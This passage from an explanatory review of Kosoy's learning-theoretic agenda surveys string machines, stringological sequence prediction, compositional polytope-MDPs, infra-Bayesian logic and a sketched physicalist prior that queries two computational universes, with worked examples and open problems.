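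Kosoy proposed this method specifically for beliefs about programs. The algorithms are well established, but their use in planning is only a suggestion. The agent would use what it has learned about programs to simplify its prior about the world, choose the best plan for the simplified prior, and look for a counterexample if the plan did worse than predicted. This assumes that the agent can sample efficiently from the prior, that planning is easy after the simplification, and that the agent can always trace a shortfall to a particular wrong prediction about a program.

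### String machines

The number of states is a poor measure of complexity for programs made of several parts. Suppose a program outputs yes only if the number of 1s is divisible by each of the first ten primes, from 2 to 29. Ten small automata with 129 states in total can check this in parallel. A single automaton needs 6,469,693,230 states, one for each remainder when the count is divided by the product of the primes. A learner whose running time grows with the number of states would be impractically slow, even though the rule can be stated in one sentence.

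String machines are meant to measure the length of the rule instead. *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (Cataltepe and Kosoy, 2024) builds them from transducers, which are devices that read an input and assemble an output under the control of internal states. A diagram shows which transducers feed which others. A transducer can also output another string machine, which a later part of the diagram runs. Without limits, this language can express any Turing machine, so it needs to be restricted.

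Cataltepe and Kosoy give each input and output a size and study how the sizes grow. Under mild conditions, for a fixed string machine that doesn't run machines built along the way, the total size of what its transducers read grows at most linearly with the size of the original inputs. But sizes can grow exponentially with the number of transducers. If 100 transducers in a row each double the size of what they receive, the output is about 10^30 times as large as the input. If only seven of them double it and the others leave it unchanged, the output is 128 times as large.

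Cataltepe and Kosoy prove a general version of this for machines that grow by one transducer at a time. The total stays polynomial in the number of transducers if three conditions hold:

- No transducer multiplies the size by more than some fixed factor.
- The number of transducers that multiply the size at all grows only logarithmically.
- The amount that each transducer adds grows at most polynomially.

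These machines can do less as a result. For example, a person can check whether a word is a palindrome by writing it backwards and comparing the two versions letter by letter. A string machine with finitely many states can reverse the word, but when it processes the two versions together, it can compare only the states in which they finish, so this method fails.

The theorems cover only deterministic machines and bound sizes. Bounding running time also requires a limit on how long each transducer takes to process an input of a given size. Kosoy wants to use string machines both for external environments and for beliefs about programs, but the 2024 results concern the machines themselves. Learning a string machine with a number of queries that depends on the length of its description remains an open problem.

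### Predicting sequences with short descriptions

The clearest recent progress is on a simpler task, in which a predictor sees a sequence one symbol at a time and guesses the next. For example, the sequence might be the outputs of a program that returns 0 if its input has an even number of 1s in binary and 1 otherwise. On the inputs 0 to 7, it outputs 01101001.

Two short blocks, 01 and 10, are enough to build this sequence. Interleaving 01 with 10, one symbol from each in turn, gives 0110. Starting with 10 instead gives 1001. Interleaving 0110 with 1001 gives 01101001. Each new layer doubles the length and needs at most two rules, so twenty layers produce more than a million symbols.

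Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction III*, calls such a construction a layered zipline program. All the rules in a layer must interleave the same number of blocks, and that number must come from a fixed list. A program's width is the number of rules in its largest layer, and a sequence's complexity is the smallest width of any program that produces it. In this example, the complexity is at most two. Kosoy gives a predictor whose mistakes and memory use both grow roughly in proportion to this complexity, apart from factors that depend on the logarithm of the sequence's length. If the complexity grows no faster than a power of that logarithm, the predictor's total running time is nearly proportional to the length.

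This is the third paper in a series that began in March 2026. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) proved mistake bounds for sequences that a small program can build by joining blocks end to end, and for sequences in which a small automaton can calculate any symbol from its position. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) studied automata that read the digits of the position from right to left, along with more general measures. One counts the equations needed to determine a sequence, where each equation can fix one symbol or set two evenly spaced selections of symbols equal. A polynomial-time predictor makes few mistakes relative to this measure, but Kosoy has no useful limit on its memory use.

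The third paper limits memory use by allowing fewer kinds of pattern. Even then, memory use grows exponentially with the length of the list of allowed block numbers. Kosoy leaves open whether prediction with fewer computing resources always requires a less expressive language or better techniques could avoid the trade-off.

These results combine a preference for simple hypotheses with fast learning and a proven guarantee, which few earlier methods do. They apply only to deterministic sequences, with no actions or rewards, so they don't cover planning. The sequence can come from any source, such as a program's outputs on successive inputs, but Kosoy has not yet connected the predictors to beliefs about Γ. She plans to extend them to random sequences and reinforcement learning first, then to metacognitive and physicalist agents.

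### Decision processes built from parts

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an environment in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. Kosoy's compositional polytope-MDPs combine small MDPs in two ways.

The first is to combine independent processes. If a factory has twenty independent machines with ten states each, and the total reward is a weighted sum of the machines' rewards, a planner can solve twenty ten-state problems instead of listing all 10^20 combinations.

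The second is to put a fast process inside a slow one. Suppose a delivery company decides each week which district a van should serve, and the driver decides each minute where to turn. The company first works out which long-run averages the driver can achieve, such as parcels delivered and fuel used per hour. These averages form a polytope, a shape with flat sides like a cube, and each point in it is an action available to the company in its weekly planning. The driver can then have saving fuel as a goal only because the weekly plan rewards it. Kosoy sees this as a natural way to define instrumental value, the value something has as a means to an end.

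With both operations, a short description can define a process with exponentially many states, and a planner can find the best policy in time polynomial in the description's length. This requires that the small processes allow no permanent mistakes, that slow processes change rarely enough for fast ones to settle between changes, and that rewards combine in a prescribed way.

The language so far describes only external environments. Kosoy had listed regret bounds and a version that uses sets of distributions among her goals for it. In her later review of the agenda, she called the search for a frugal language "still very much open" and mentioned an unpublished draft on these processes by researchers she had mentored. Separate work on decision processes with sets of distributions lets an agent merge many detailed states into one coarse state and leave the details to Murphy, and the resulting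 guarantee still holds for the full process.

*Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu, 2025) uses category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together, to find the minimal assumptions under which decision processes that model separate tasks combine reliably. These processes also model external tasks rather than unknown program outputs.

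### A logic whose statements are sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesian logic builds hypotheses out of statements that each represent a set of distributions or contributions. Joining two statements with "and" gives the intersection of their sets, while joining them with "or" gives the smallest convex set that contains both.

Suppose three statements give a program P a probability of exactly 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively, of outputting yes. One version of the logic allows only sets of distributions defined by linear equations. Any linear equation that holds at both 0.3 and 0.5 holds at every probability, so "0.3 or 0.5" allows all probabilities from 0 to 1. The same is true of the other two pairs, so joining any two of these mutually exclusive statements with "or" rules nothing out. In ordinary logic this would be a contradiction, because exactly one statement in each pair would have to be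 true, which is impossible with three statements.

Kosoy conjectures that a computer can check in polynomial time whether a collection of statements without "for all" or "there exists" is consistent in this version. The same problem in ordinary logic is NP-hard. As evidence, she offers a method for a closely related logic in which statements stand for lines, planes and similar spaces. The method assigns each statement a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers for a pair like those above must add up to 1. Here, assigning 1/2 to all three statements works. Computers can solve such systems of linear equations and inequalities quickly, but Kosoy hasn't proved that a solution always means the statements are consistent.

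The faster logic could have a drawback for beliefs about programs. If the three statements were plain facts about outputs, no computational universe could satisfy all the conditions, but the contradiction would not be derivable in the logic. An agent could add axioms that force such statements to behave like ordinary facts, but these might make the problem hard again.

Kosoy intended the logic for describing external environments, with a prior that favours short formulas. The most expressive version is still not fully defined, partly because "and" can behave discontinuously on infinite sets. A simpler version is fully defined but seems less natural for this purpose. Kosoy reported no new results on the logic in her later review.

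### A prior that queries two computational universes

None of these languages yet describes how programs are connected to physics. Kosoy has sketched a prior that does, as part of her proposal for what a physicalist agent should learn. Each hypothesis is a Turing machine M that can look up program outputs in two computational universes, γ and γ′, where γ is the one the agent supposes is correct. M decides whether γ′ is also compatible with the physical world, and α is the set of universes it accepts. M may reject γ′ only if it has looked up some program in both universes and found different outputs.

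Suppose a screen shows P's output and nothing in the world depends on Q. The machine for this hypothesis looks up P in both universes and rejects γ′ if the outputs differ. If γ is the universe in which both programs output yes, the results are:

| Outputs of P and Q in γ′ | Does M find a difference? | Is γ′ in α? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | No | Yes |
| Yes, no | No | Yes |
| No, yes | Yes | No |
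| No, no | Yes | No |

The world therefore settles P's output but not Q's. M can't reject the second universe, because it never looked up Q. The rule reflects the idea that the physical world can rule out an output only by depending on it. It also ensures that γ always belongs to α, since M can't find a difference between γ and itself.

M can also read random bits, as well as ambiguous bits that Murphy chooses. If M looks up P only when a random bit is 1, the world settles P's output with probability 1/2. If the bit is ambiguous instead, the agent assigns no definite probability to this.

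The rule doesn't guarantee that the second requirement for a physicalist prior is met, which concerns worlds consistent with more than one universe. For example, a machine could reject γ′ only when P outputs yes in γ and no in γ′. If P outputs yes, the world is then consistent only with yes, but if P outputs no, the world is consistent with both outputs. The prior therefore has to allow the world consistent with both when P outputs yes as well, and the smallest extension that meets the requirement adds it.

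A short machine can describe an enormous α without listing its members, even if Γ is infinite. The hypothesis also specifies α directly, so the agent doesn't have to derive it with the bridge transform. Kosoy modelled the sketch on the Solomonoff prior, so the prior favours simple hypotheses and is rich enough for the real world. But its machines can run for any length of time or never halt, so it gives no way to plan or learn in polynomial time. A frugal version might replace the Turing machines with throttled string machines and keep the same rule about rejecting universes. Nobody has yet shown that such a prior would be both rich enough and tractable enough.
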